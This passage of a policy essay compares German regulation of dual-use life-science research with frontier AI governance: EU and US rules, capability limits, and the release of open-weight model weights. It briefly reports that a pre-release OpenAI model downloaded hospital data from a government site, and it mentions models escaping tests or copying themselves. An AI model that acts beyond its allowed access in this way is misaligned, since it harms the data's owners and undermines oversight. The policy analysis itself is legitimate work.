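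She is persuasive about the duty to consult a commission, which leaves researchers free to go ahead, but the critics are more persuasive about the exception to the presumption. If "direct" has its usual meaning, hardly any basic research could qualify for the exception, and the presumption would be close to a ban. But the critics' preferred remedy, containment, deals mainly with accidents, and even a perfectly sealed laboratory would not stop a terrorist from reading the published method. The critics answered that a terrorist would need far more than a published method, so their legal conclusion depends partly on tacit knowledge remaining scarce.

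### Company laboratories and the end of research

Private companies do most of the research on the most capable AI models. The German Ethics Council wrote that Article 5(3) covers industrial research, but noted in a footnote that this is disputed. If it does, it protects a company's investigation of how a model behaves, because that is a serious, planned attempt to establish truth, even if the company also hopes to earn money. Selling access to a chatbot is not such an attempt. A company could claim occupational freedom for that business, but the Basic Law expressly allows parliament to regulate how people practise their occupations.

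A government that wanted to restrict AI would therefore need a stronger justification for stopping an experiment than for stopping a product. Most leading AI companies are American, and the US constitution has no separate guarantee for research. These companies might rely on free speech instead, at least for publication. Teetzmann mentioned a 1999 decision in which an American appeals court found export controls on technology unconstitutional because they restrained publication in advance, though the court later withdrew that decision.

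In biology, it is fairly clear where research ends. A virus is either inside the laboratory or outside it, and nobody releases one as the next step in product development. The boundary is less clear in AI, because developers use new models for their own programming and research before they sell them, and they test agents with access to real websites. The OpenAI model that downloaded hospital data from a government site had not been released to the public, but it was already acting on a site that OpenAI did not own.

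The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. It exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This is sensible because the exemption then depends on whether people outside the laboratory are exposed, not on what the company calls the activity. The Act's approach does less to address loss of control. A model that escaped from an isolated test would, like a pathogen leaking from a laboratory, expose outsiders even though nobody had planned to test it on them. To address that danger, a law has to set conditions on the research itself. A company could then invoke its freedom of research, and the state could reply that this freedom has never entitled a virologist to work without containment.

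### Red lines, bans and capability limits

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on general prohibitions, covering both what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. Its examples include giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval. These red lines have no exception for useful cases, so they are stricter than the German presumption. In German biology, the Joint Committee that the DFG and the Leopoldina later set up declined to draw any red lines.

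Most bans on the use of a system do not restrict research much. The AI Act already prohibits several practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, by forbidding companies to sell systems for them and anyone to use those systems. A researcher can still study how social scoring works. A ban on self-copying would restrict research more, because developers may want to test whether a model can copy itself. Without an exception for contained tests, the ban would prevent them from detecting the danger.

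The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is closer to the German proposal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Like the presumption of inadmissibility, the prohibition would forbid a type of work until stated conditions are met.

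The conditions are very different, though. The German minority would have allowed a dangerous experiment if it promised a large enough benefit to health, without requiring researchers to prove that nothing could go wrong. The superintelligence statement has no exception for benefits, so even a probable cure for cancer would not justify going ahead without agreement that the system was controllable. The difference is reasonable if the feared outcome is extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because no later benefit could make up for it. But the German rule is easier to apply, because a commission can examine one application and vote on it. Under the statement, somebody would first have to decide when a scientific consensus exists and how to measure public support.

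The German rule also describes a serious epidemic, an outcome virologists understand. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and developers can't be sure before training a model how capable it will be. A ban on superintelligence therefore has to stop the work some way before developers reach it, which requires a measurable limit.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the leading laboratories to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and to revise that limit over time. A laboratory could exceed the current limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

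This amounts to a series of presumptions of inadmissibility, each of which a developer can overcome by demonstrating safety. Like a general rule, it has the advantage that the developer must make its case before going further, and doubt counts against the developer. Like case-by-case review, it requires somebody to judge the safeguards each time. The proposal depends heavily on who judges, because if the laboratories judge each other, all of them have an interest in going ahead.

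It also depends on the measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that falls as base models improve.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on the idea, but he argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. The measure might also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A company could then stay below the limit on text prediction while its model became much better at acting in the world.

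This is a serious objection to perplexity, but only a partial one to capability limits. The AI Act's computation threshold has the same weakness and a similar remedy. A limit could combine a simple number, which triggers a review, with direct tests of feared abilities, such as evading human control or carrying out AI research without help. Developers would have to agree on these tests before they knew the results. If Germany wanted to make such a limit binding, parliament would have to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive, because it could not leave such an important choice to the companies.

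## Codes of conduct, funding conditions and a review commission

The Council's members disagreed about bans, but they agreed on a system for reviewing dangerous projects one at a time. Scientists would write a national code of conduct, parliament would set up a DURC Commission, and funders would make their grants depend on both.

### The codes that scientists already had

In early 2014, three large German research organisations had codes that dealt with misuse: the DFG and two groups of research institutes, the Max Planck Society and the Leibniz Association.

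The DFG asked scientists to consider possible misuse before they started work, to note their assessment in the laboratory journal and to mention the issue when they applied for funding. Its review boards had to examine these applications carefully, but the DFG gave them no criteria for doing so. The German Ethics Council concluded that even experiments meant to make a microbe more suitable as a weapon could still get public funding. The ferret experiments could also get it unless a review board objected.

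The Max Planck Society went further, requiring its researchers to give up a project, as a last resort, if the risks were disproportionate or impossible to limit. Its ethics commission could question the people involved. The Leibniz Association concentrated on practical security, such as controlling who could enter a laboratory or receive samples. It also protected staff who reported suspected misuse, but it did not try to influence what research its institutes did.

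| | DFG | Max Planck Society | Leibniz Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Dangerous microbes and toxins | Misuse of research in any field | Handling of biological materials |
| Criteria for giving up a project | No | Yes | No |
| Withholding results | Considered publication bans unsuitable | Possible as a last resort | Only a general duty to reduce the risk |
| Special ethics commission | No | Yes | No |

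The three codes left out many researchers. They did not apply to universities that received no DFG money and did not work with Max Planck institutes. They also did not apply to projects funded by federal ministries, although two federal ministers had asked the Council whether the codes were sufficient.

BIO Deutschland, an association of about 300 biotechnology companies, had adopted the DFG's code almost unchanged, so its code had no firm limits either. Companies that make DNA to order had done better. Under two agreements from 2009, they compare each order with databases of dangerous genes, check who the customer is and keep the records for eight years. These checks are much narrower than an ethics code, but outsiders can verify whether a company has done them.

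Vöneky admitted in her 2014 interview that there was no empirical proof that codes of conduct work. She still wanted a national code, partly because writing it would make scientists think about misuse. This is a good reason to involve many scientists in the drafting, but those who receive the finished text years later would get little of that benefit.

### The national code, step by step

The Council wanted universities, research institutes and scientific societies to write the code of conduct together, with help from the Robert Koch Institute and the security agencies. All relevant public and private laboratories would then expressly adopt it.

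Suppose a virologist wants to know whether a virus on the agent list could start to spread between people. She plans to alter it until it spreads between laboratory animals. She has already classified the project as DURC and recorded her reasons. Under the code she would then take these steps:

1. She identifies the aims and the risks of the project.
2. She checks whether a less risky method could achieve the same aims, such as comparing viruses that already occur in nature.
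3. She finds out whether remedies exist in case something goes wrong, or whether anyone is researching them alongside the project.
4. She weighs the benefits against the risks, and gives up the project if the risks are unjustifiable.
5. If she goes ahead, she monitors the project, reassessing and reducing the risks at regular intervals.
6. Before she publishes, she considers whether the results would make misuse so much easier that she should withhold some or all of them.

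The second step makes the fourth more accurate. If a study of natural viruses would provide most of the same knowledge, the benefit of the dangerous experiment is only the small amount of knowledge it adds. A researcher who skipped the comparison would count all of the knowledge as a benefit of the experiment.

The sixth step comes too late, because the benefit often depends on publication. Health authorities can only watch for dangerous mutations if somebody tells them which ones to look for. A researcher could justify the project in step four by its value to those authorities, then decide in step six that the results are too dangerous to share, leaving the world with the risk and little of the benefit. The US health department handled this better in its 2013 rules for funding H5N1 experiments, which required officials to consider beforehand whether the researchers would be able to share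 the information broadly. The German code should have required a publication plan as part of weighing risks and benefits, and kept the later check for unexpected results.

The code also had no scale for benefits or risks, so researchers could judge the same project differently depending on how cautious they were. That is tolerable for most biosecurity-relevant work, but for DURC the Council wanted someone other than the researcher to judge the project as well.

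A code of conduct can have legal effects even though it is not a law. An employer can write it into contracts, and the Council expected that breaching a code's duties of care would usually count as negligence in a lawsuit.

### Grants and the local officer

The funding condition was meant to give the code more force. Public and private funders in Germany would support a DURC project only if its lead scientist had agreed to follow the code and the DURC Commission had not voted against the project. If the commission had approved it with conditions, the funder would copy these into the grant letter, making the commission's advice binding on the scientist.

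Each institution would also have a DURC officer to advise researchers from the planning stage and monitor their projects. The Council proposed giving this job to the biosafety officers whom German laboratories already appoint under the Genetic Engineering Act, rather than creating a new post. This would be cheap and quick, but biosafety officers are experts in containing microbes, which does not prepare them to judge how someone else could misuse a published method. They also work for the institution whose projects they would monitor.

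Training was important to the whole plan because the people who first decide whether a project is dual use research of concern (DURC) may never have heard the term. The Council wanted biosecurity taught in university courses and in the vocational training of laboratory staff.

### The DURC Commission

The commission would consist of experts in the life sciences and in security, together with people from civil society who know about biosecurity. The Council left the number of members, their selection and the voting rules to parliament.

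These details would largely determine how strict the commission was. An interviewer suggested to Vöneky that scientists on such bodies tend to decide in favour of research. She agreed that the commission must not be a fig leaf, and thought that a membership of 90% natural scientists would be wrong because security questions involve difficult value judgements. Members of parliament shared this concern when they met the Council on the evening of the handover. Most of their questions were about the commission's composition and the role of its recommendations in funding, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Infobrief* (2014).

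The Council suggested attaching the commission to an existing institution such as the Robert Koch Institute. The commission would have worked closely with the Central Committee on Biological Safety, which already advises on genetic engineering. This arrangement would have saved money and provided expertise. But the Robert Koch Institute also does research on pathogens, so the commission might have had to vote on the institute's own projects.

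Germany would have a single national commission. Others had proposed one at every university, which Vöneky considered wasteful with so few projects. She also doubted that local commissions could find enough security experts or apply the same standards.

For each project, the commission would vote on whether the benefits justified the risks. It would also recommend safer alternatives, monitoring, limits on cooperation with other laboratories, and what to publish. Researchers could ask it for advice while they were still planning, when an experiment is easiest to change. But a commission that has helped to design a project may find it hard to vote against it.

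The commission would also receive reports from whistleblowers, document them and investigate where necessary. Such reports could reveal the most worrying projects, those that a laboratory had wrongly classified as harmless and never submitted. Researchers would have to give the commission information about DURC projects, but the Council did not say whether the commission could demand records from a laboratory that denied doing any DURC. The Council also did not recommend protecting whistleblowers, although the Leibniz Association's code already offered such protection.

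### What would have been binding

Parliament would have made some of these duties law. The law would have required researchers in public and private laboratories to check whether a project was DURC, document the answer, consult the commission before starting and keep it informed afterwards. The recommendations mention no penalty for researchers who failed to comply.

The commission's vote would have been advisory. Under the Council's recommendations, a negative vote would have stopped funding for the work without prohibiting the work itself. But the Council addressed the funding rule to the funding bodies and did not list it among the matters the new law should cover, so a funder that ignored a negative vote would not necessarily have broken the law.

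It was easy to confuse advice with prohibition. Vöneky said in her interview that the commission could prohibit individual projects. At the press conference with Woopen three months earlier, Vöneky had been more exact, stressing that the majority was proposing a consultation procedure for the time being, not an approval procedure.

### One project with public and private money

This distinction could determine whether the virologist's experiment took place. Suppose first that she works at a university and applies to the DFG for a grant. Her biosafety officer reads the plan, and she submits it to the commission. The members think a study of natural viruses would provide most of the benefit and vote against the experiment. The DFG turns down her application. She has no other money, so the experiment doesn't happen.

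The system can fail even here. If the researcher had recorded that her project was not DURC, the commission would never have seen it unless a DFG reviewer noticed or a colleague reported her. She could also seek funding abroad, because the rule was for funding bodies in Germany. The Dutch ferret experiments, for example, had American funding. Or she might manage with her university's basic budget, since the Council did not explain what a university should do with money it already had. The university could still stop her if it had made the code part of her contract.

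If she instead worked for a company that funded the experiment with its own money, the law would still require her to consult the commission, and the commission would vote against the project for the same reasons. But there would be no grant to refuse, so the company could begin the next day if it met the ordinary rules on laboratory safety and genetic engineering. Its managers might hesitate, because a court could later treat the vote as evidence that they knew the danger, but they would be free to proceed.

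The USA has had the same gap. Its 2013 rules on dual-use research of concern were voluntary for work without federal money. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, finds gaps for privately funded research in the 2024 policy too. An executive order superseded that policy before its planned start date, and by late July 2026 the government had not finished a replacement.

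The gap may be fairly small in biology, since few companies can expect to earn money by making a virus more contagious. It would be very large in AI, where companies pay for most of the leading research and expect to profit from more capable models.

### Approval by a federal authority

Some Council members wanted to close the gap immediately by requiring every DURC project to get approval from a federal authority, perhaps the Robert Koch Institute. They modeled this on the approval procedure in the Genetic Engineering Act. The authority would consult scientific experts and could attach conditions, such as outside monitoring or limits on publication. It would refuse approval only as a last resort.

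| | Code of conduct | Consulting the commission | Federal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate, since researchers decide | Researchers wait for a vote | Researchers wait for the experts and then the authority |
| Expertise | The researcher's own | Biology, security and civil society | The same, if the authority asks the commission |
| Court review | Indirect, through employment or liability cases | Little to challenge, because the vote is advice | Yes |
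| Can it stop a project? | Only if an employer enforces it | Only if the project needs a grant from a cooperating funder | Yes, whoever pays |

The majority's plan would not necessarily have been much faster than requiring official approval. Researchers would have had to consult the commission before starting under both systems, and most of the delay would have come from the experts' assessment. With so few projects a year, an official decision at the end need not have added much. Vöneky argued for a commission because bans need precise wording and go out of date, while a commission can judge each new case. This is a strong argument against bans, but not against requiring approval, which would also have been decided case by case.

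Requiring approval would also have protected researchers better in one respect. The Council noted that a court could review a federal agency's decision. An advisory vote, though milder, could lead to a scientist losing her grant and end her project with hardly any judicial review, since the constitution gives nobody a right to a particular grant.

The majority's best argument is that compulsory approval restricts a constitutional freedom for every project, even harmless ones, so the state should first find out whether advice is enough. The Council wanted the government to examine this after four years. That was reasonable for university research, where a negative vote would usually be effective. But it was already clear in 2014 that the vote had no force over companies, so there was nothing to gain by waiting in their case.

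### Recommendations for the EU and the world

Vöneky warned in her interview that national rules can move research abroad. At the press conference, she said the whole Council agreed that uniform European or international standards were in principle the best solution.

The Council wanted scientists to work towards an international consensus on responsible research. It also wanted Germany to promote a common definition of DURC and eventually a treaty on the principles and limits of such work that would consider developing countries' interests. A non-binding declaration by the WHO or UNESCO could be the first step. The WHO published a global guidance framework for the life sciences in 2022, but it is voluntary, and Zhang lists the lack of an enforcement mechanism as its limitation.

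The Council also wanted the EU to fund DURC only under the conditions proposed for Germany, and to consider setting up its own DURC Commission. This mattered because the EU had spent 396.9 million euros since 2007 on projects related to highly pathogenic agents. Under its funding rules, the EU does not fund an activity in a member state that forbids it. A negative vote in Germany would not have forbidden the research, so this rule would not have applied.

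### Company frameworks and the EU code for AI

The nearest thing to a scientific code in AI is a company's safety framework, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for example, are more specific than anything in the German code, which told researchers to weigh risks without describing any level of risk that would be too high.

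Each AI company writes its own safety framework and can change it. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. German science had a similar patchwork of codes in 2014, although the DFG and the Max Planck Society were not commercial competitors.

The EU has combined a code of practice with a law, as the German Ethics Council wanted for biosecurity. Independent experts drafted the code, which covers general-purpose AI, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

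A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets criteria for acceptable risk in advance and goes ahead only if the model meets them. It reports to the Commission's AI Office on each model and on serious incidents, with deadlines of two to fifteen days after it learns of an incident. These deadlines help less if a company notices an incident late, as OpenAI did with many of the incidents it disclosed in 2026.

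Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act. To enforce these duties, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these decisions in court. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, an early sign that it intends to use these powers.

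The EU arrangement avoids the main weakness of the German plan because it applies to companies that spend their own money. But it doesn't require an independent body to vote before training starts, whereas the DURC Commission would have examined a project before it began and voted on whether the benefits justified the risks. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computation threshold, so officials can know about the model during training. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the EU's small evaluation unit can hardly examine all these criteria in depth.

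### The American framework

The US government has acquired the power to stop a release with much less legislation to support it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a voluntary framework for the most capable models. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency designates these "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government to reply, and that developers have limited means of challenging a designation.

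The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August article from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing.

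Its author repeated the description in the legal publication Lawfare in October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The two articles count as one opinion, but a different think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same view earlier in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which called the order an involuntary licensing or preapproval regime in all but name.

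The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that it does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This may be true in a narrow sense, since the order requires no approval. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose public access to its best models, so it had good reason to treat a request as mandatory.

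| | Who sets the standard? | Is it public? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company | Yes, in outline | The company |
| EU code and AI Act | The law and the code, but the company defines acceptable risk | Yes | The European Commission, subject to the courts |
| US framework | The government | No | In practice, the government |

The American method is fast, and the government can use secret intelligence that a public commission would never see. It also restrained a private company, which the German commission could not have done. But nobody outside the government can tell whether it stopped a model because the model was dangerous or because officials disliked the company. Conner raises this concern about Anthropic's case, since the administration was already in a legal dispute with the company.

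Conner would keep the power. He wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. His proposal resembles the federal authority that some of the Council's members wanted. It would let companies contest a decision and let the public find out what the government had decided and why.

### Publishing the weights of a model

The last decision in the dispute over the ferret experiments was whether to publish the methods. AI developers face a similar decision about whether to release a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. Anyone who has the weights of an "open-weight" model can run and alter it on their own computers without the developer monitoring them.

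The comparison understates the danger in one way. A reader of the ferret papers would still have needed the virus, a laboratory and a great deal of skill, whereas a downloaded model can do much of the work itself. Publishing weights is therefore closer to handing out the virus than to publishing the methods for making it. However, the largest models need expensive computers, and many people download them for legitimate reasons, including safety research.

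Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried a compromise in October 2026 with its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. A version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the release version solved 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considered such a frank account unusual for a model launch.

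The US biosecurity board's first advice on the ferret papers was a similar compromise. Moonshot's cuts removed only about a tenth of the model's successes. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so Moonshot still gave the public a far more capable hacking tool than before.

Moonshot can reply that the release made little difference to attackers, because DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test. The 2012 WHO meeting used a related argument for publishing the ferret papers in full. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but as a general rule it lets the least cautious developer set the standard, since everyone else may then publish models up to the same level.

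Governments have few options once a model's weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at certain points. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but this does not delete copies people have already downloaded. American law may also limit what the government can do before publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections anyway. German researchers would probably rely on the freedom to publish, which the Council regarded as part of the freedom of research.

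A review therefore has to take place before the weights become public, and Moonshot's timetable shows how this could work. The company began offering K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which left up to twelve days in which outsiders could use the model and Moonshot could still withdraw it. A commission could use such an interval to test the model and vote on releasing the weights. Twelve days would be very short for part-time experts, but a developer could wait longer because its customers would already be using the model.

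## What German science and politics did with the recommendations

Germany never passed the DURC law or created the central commission that the Council had asked for. Instead, universities and research institutes set up more than 120 local committees, whose votes are not binding. The plan for these committees appeared three weeks after the Council's opinion.

### The rival plan of May 2014

The plan came from the DFG and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. They formed a working group in 2013, while the Council was still drafting its opinion, and used the Max Planck Society's code as their model. The resulting document, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2014), is dated 28 May, and they presented it in Berlin on 26 June.

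It applies to every discipline. Its examples include materials research that could lead to new weapons, speech recognition that could help with illegal surveillance, and works of law and philosophy that could be used to justify human rights violations. Researchers should consider how others might misuse their work, reduce the risks and think about the effects of publication before they begin. They should give up a project as a last resort, even if no law forbids it. They should also record the risks and show the record to a committee at their institution or to the institution's management. These committees, called KEFs, would advise researchers, mediate in disagreements and make recommendations on projects.

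The Council's code of conduct would have contained much the same advice for researchers. The plans differed in what they required of a researcher who didn't want advice. The Council would have obliged her to consult the national commission and made her grant depend on its vote. The rival plan required her to mention the risks in her grant application but didn't make the grant depend on a committee's vote.

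The DFG and the Leopoldina argued that legal rules can only partly deal with these risks, because research changes quickly and its results are hard to foresee. Scientists, they said, know their subject, can notice new problems early and adapt their rules without waiting for parliament.

The DFG's president, Peter Strohschneider, gave a more careful version in November 2014 at a symposium the two organisations held jointly with the Council. Leopoldina's *Freiheit und Verantwortung der Wissenschaft* (2015) documents the event. He said that scientific knowledge is as neutral as a hammer, which can drive in nails or smash skulls. He accepted that society might be able to set limits where the consequences of research are clear, for instance in parts of the life sciences. This is much harder in computer science or psychology, and he concluded that researchers themselves have to take responsibility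 for what they study and publish.

His concession matters because the Council wanted to regulate only part of the life sciences. His argument counts against a single law for all disciplines but barely weakens the case for a narrow law on DURC. The wide scope still changed the debate, because anyone who defended the narrow law now had to explain why it left out every other field.

The DFG also had an interest in the outcome. Under the Council's plan, it would have had to turn down projects because of a vote by a commission it did not control. It may have believed its own argument, but it was one of the organisations whose freedom the Council wanted to limit. Christof Potthof of the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk complained in *Mehr Biosecurity!* (2014) that the two organisations were once again recommending solutions internal to science.

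### What the virologists wanted

The researchers a DURC law would have affected most were less opposed to outside review than one might expect. The Society for Virology commented on the opinion in June 2014. Two networks of researchers who study zoonoses, diseases that pass between animals and people, followed in November with the *Stellungnahme der Nationalen Forschungsplattform für Zoonosen und der AG Zoonosen und Infektionsforschung* (TMF and Nationale Forschungsplattform für Zoonosen, 2014).

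The zoonosis researchers supported a general code and offered to help write it. They also agreed with the Council that someone outside the project should analyse the risks of an experiment with dual-use potential before it starts. They objected to creating a new commission for this, because the German life sciences were already heavily regulated. They preferred the virologists' idea that parliament should give the job to the existing Central Committee on Biological Safety.

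This compromise would have kept a central review with a basis in law, at little extra cost. The drawback was that the committee's expertise lay in containment, not misuse. Campaigners didn't trust it either, and at the Council's hearing Potthof had already argued against giving it the task. Parliament could have met both objections by adding security experts and members from civil society. But the zoonosis researchers also wrote that they largely agreed with the DFG and the Leopoldina, and the self-regulation plan went ahead.

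### The Joint Committee starts work

In October 2014, the DFG and the Leopoldina decided to set up a Joint Committee on security-relevant research, which first met in February 2015. Its twelve members included a virologist, a computer scientist, a theologian, lawyers and an official of the Robert Koch Institute. The committee was to get local ethics committees (KEFs) established, ideally at all research institutions by 2017, and to monitor progress. The institutions remained responsible for individual cases.

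The joint committee of the Leopoldina and the DFG contacted 512 universities, institutes and research organisations, according to its first report, *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* (2016). By October 2016, 100 of them had named a contact person. Of these, 16 had set up a committee for the ethics of security-relevant research (KEF) or decided to, and another 15 had given the task to an existing committee. Most of the rest were still planning or discussing a KEF, or had no plans for one. The total of 512 makes the response look worse than it was, because it includes 55 colleges of art and music, which seldom do research that could be misused.

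### The hearing and the vote

Parliament moved more slowly. The Bundestag referred the Council's opinion to six of its committees in February 2015, nine months after publication. Woopen, the Council's chair, briefed the committees in private on 25 February, twelve days after the Joint Committee first met. Members of parliament could therefore compare the Council's proposal with the Joint Committee, which already existed.

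The Greens, then in opposition, took up the Council's plan. Gehring, Ebner and colleagues (2015), in *Biosicherheit bei Hochrisikoforschung in den Lebenswissenschaften stärken*, called for a DURC law, a DURC Commission and no funding for projects that received a negative vote. They presented these measures as an addition to self-regulation, so parliament did not have to choose between the two.

The research committee heard six experts on 4 November 2015. Four of them, the president of the Leopoldina and three members of the Joint Committee, were tied to the rival plan. One of these four, the lawyer Jochen Taupitz, was also a member of the German Ethics Council. The experts from the Joint Committee said that the dual-use problem affects all research and that a law could hardly solve it without restricting scientific freedom too much. They proposed awareness, local advice and personal responsibility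 as a better way to reduce the risks.

Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, a member of the German Ethics Council and a former state secretary, defended the Council's plan in *Stellungnahme Öffentliches Fachgespräch zum Thema „Wissenschaftliche Verantwortung“* (Catenhusen, 2015). He wanted the commission to judge DURC projects by criteria set by parliament. He thought that general dual-use committees would be unable to vote on work in such a high-security field. He also argued on democratic grounds that freedom of research is too important for scientists alone to decide its limits, so parliament has to set them.

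The Joint Committee's experts had a good answer on how to regulate dual use in all of science, though nobody had asked them about that. They had less to say about the few DURC projects that the proposed law would have covered. Leopoldina and the DFG, which are not neutral on this point, reported that members of parliament were nonetheless impressed by how quickly the scientists had acted.

The research committee recommended rejecting the Greens' motion (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, 2016). The Bundestag debated it on 9 June 2016. Gehring (2016), in *Rede zum grünen Antrag „Biosicherheit bei Hochrisikoforschung in den Lebenswissenschaften stärken“*, called the motion the first parliamentary initiative on the subject. He criticised the DFG and Leopoldina rules as too loose, and too general for high-risk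 research. The Left Party's speaker went further and wanted to ban any research in this area that failed ethical requirements, whoever funded it.

The closest thing to an official reply to the Council came from the governing parties in this debate. Stephan Albani of the Christian Democrats called self-commitment by scientists, without additional laws, the best way. René Röspel of the Social Democrats wanted to spend one or two years watching what the scientists did. If they proved unable to act, he said, parliament would have to discuss a commission, which he described as an "emergency reserve" and the worst option. Sybille Benning of the Christian Democrats promised to examine the results after 2017 and act on them. The coalition then voted down the motion, with the Greens voting for it and the Left abstaining.

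Waiting two years was defensible, since a voluntary system deserves a trial before a state restricts a constitutional freedom. But nobody said what would count as failure, who would check or where the data would come from. In March 2018, when Röspel's two years were nearly over, some institutions were still planning their committees and others had no plans for one. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018) reported only anecdotal evidence of how existing committees handled suspicious projects. So even a conscientious parliament could not yet have judged the trial.

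### What exists today

Germany still appears to have neither a DURC law nor a central commission, though the evidence is indirect but consistent. The Bundestag research service's 2021 review of biosecurity policy since 2014 began with the rejected motion. In October 2025 an expert was still asking parliament for a binding definition of security-relevant research and a national body to maintain it. The guidance KEFs received in 2026 leaves the final decision to the researcher.

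In the motion *Gefahrbringende Anwendungsbereiche der Virenforschung verbieten* (Kaufmann, Braun and colleagues, 2023), the AfD went much further than the Council and demanded a general ban on gain-of-function research. Every other party in the responsible Bundestag committee, including the Greens, voted against it. Even the stricter members of the Council had wanted an exception for experiments with a probable and overriding health benefit, so this vote is weak evidence of how parliament would judge their proposal. The motion may have made the subject less attractive to other parties.

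### 124 cases in eight years

The best evidence on the KEFs comes from the Joint Committee's fifth report, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Sicherheitsinteressen in Zeiten geopolitischer Polarisierung* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), which counted at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies advising more than 300 institutions. In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the committees reported at least 124 cases and wholly rejected nine, about 7%.

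That is roughly one case per committee in eight years, but this understates the rate because most of the committees did not exist at the start. If their number grew steadily from 31 in 2016 to 122 in 2023, each heard a case about every five years on average. Members usually serve for four years, so a typical member might never see one. Some committees probably dealt with several cases and many with none.

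These figures support Vöneky's objection that local commissions would be wasteful. A single national commission would have seen all 124 cases, about 15 a year. It would have learned from each one and could have treated similar projects alike. A local committee that gets its first difficult virus experiment after five years has almost no experience to draw on. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert admit that in many places the work is not yet firmly established and expertise gets lost again.

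A low number of cases doesn't necessarily mean the committees have failed, since a safeguard can be useful even if it is rarely needed. The committees also exist to make researchers think about misuse, and some of that thinking happens without a formal case. But researchers have to know about the committees to consult them, and the same report finds that the committees often lack visibility and acceptance.

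The rejection rate is even harder to interpret. A rate of 7% could mean that most projects were harmless, that the committees made them safer by attaching conditions, or that scientists are lenient with their colleagues. The figure covers only complete rejections, so it leaves out projects that a committee changed substantially. It also leaves out projects that nobody submitted, which may include the most worrying one, since consultation is mostly voluntary and the researchers who come forward are probably more careful than average. Rejected projects may also have gone ahead, because the researchers were free to continue.

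The cases were not limited to pathogens. The committees also discussed data protection, export controls, foreign partners and military funding. The Council had expected fewer than ten DURC projects a year in the life sciences, or fewer than 80 in eight years. If a large share of the 124 cases concerned other subjects, the committees saw far fewer DURC projects than that. In that case, either the Council's rough estimate was too high or some projects never reached a committee, and the surveys don't show which.

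Someone independent could check this fairly cheaply by taking a random sample of recent projects on dangerous pathogens, applying the definition to each, and counting how many of those that needed review had received it. The result would be better evidence of how well self-regulation works than the number of committees.

### The guidance of 2026

The Joint Committee has drawn on these cases to write instructions for KEFs. DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, published in 2026, contains 16 questions and a model statute dated 5 December 2025.

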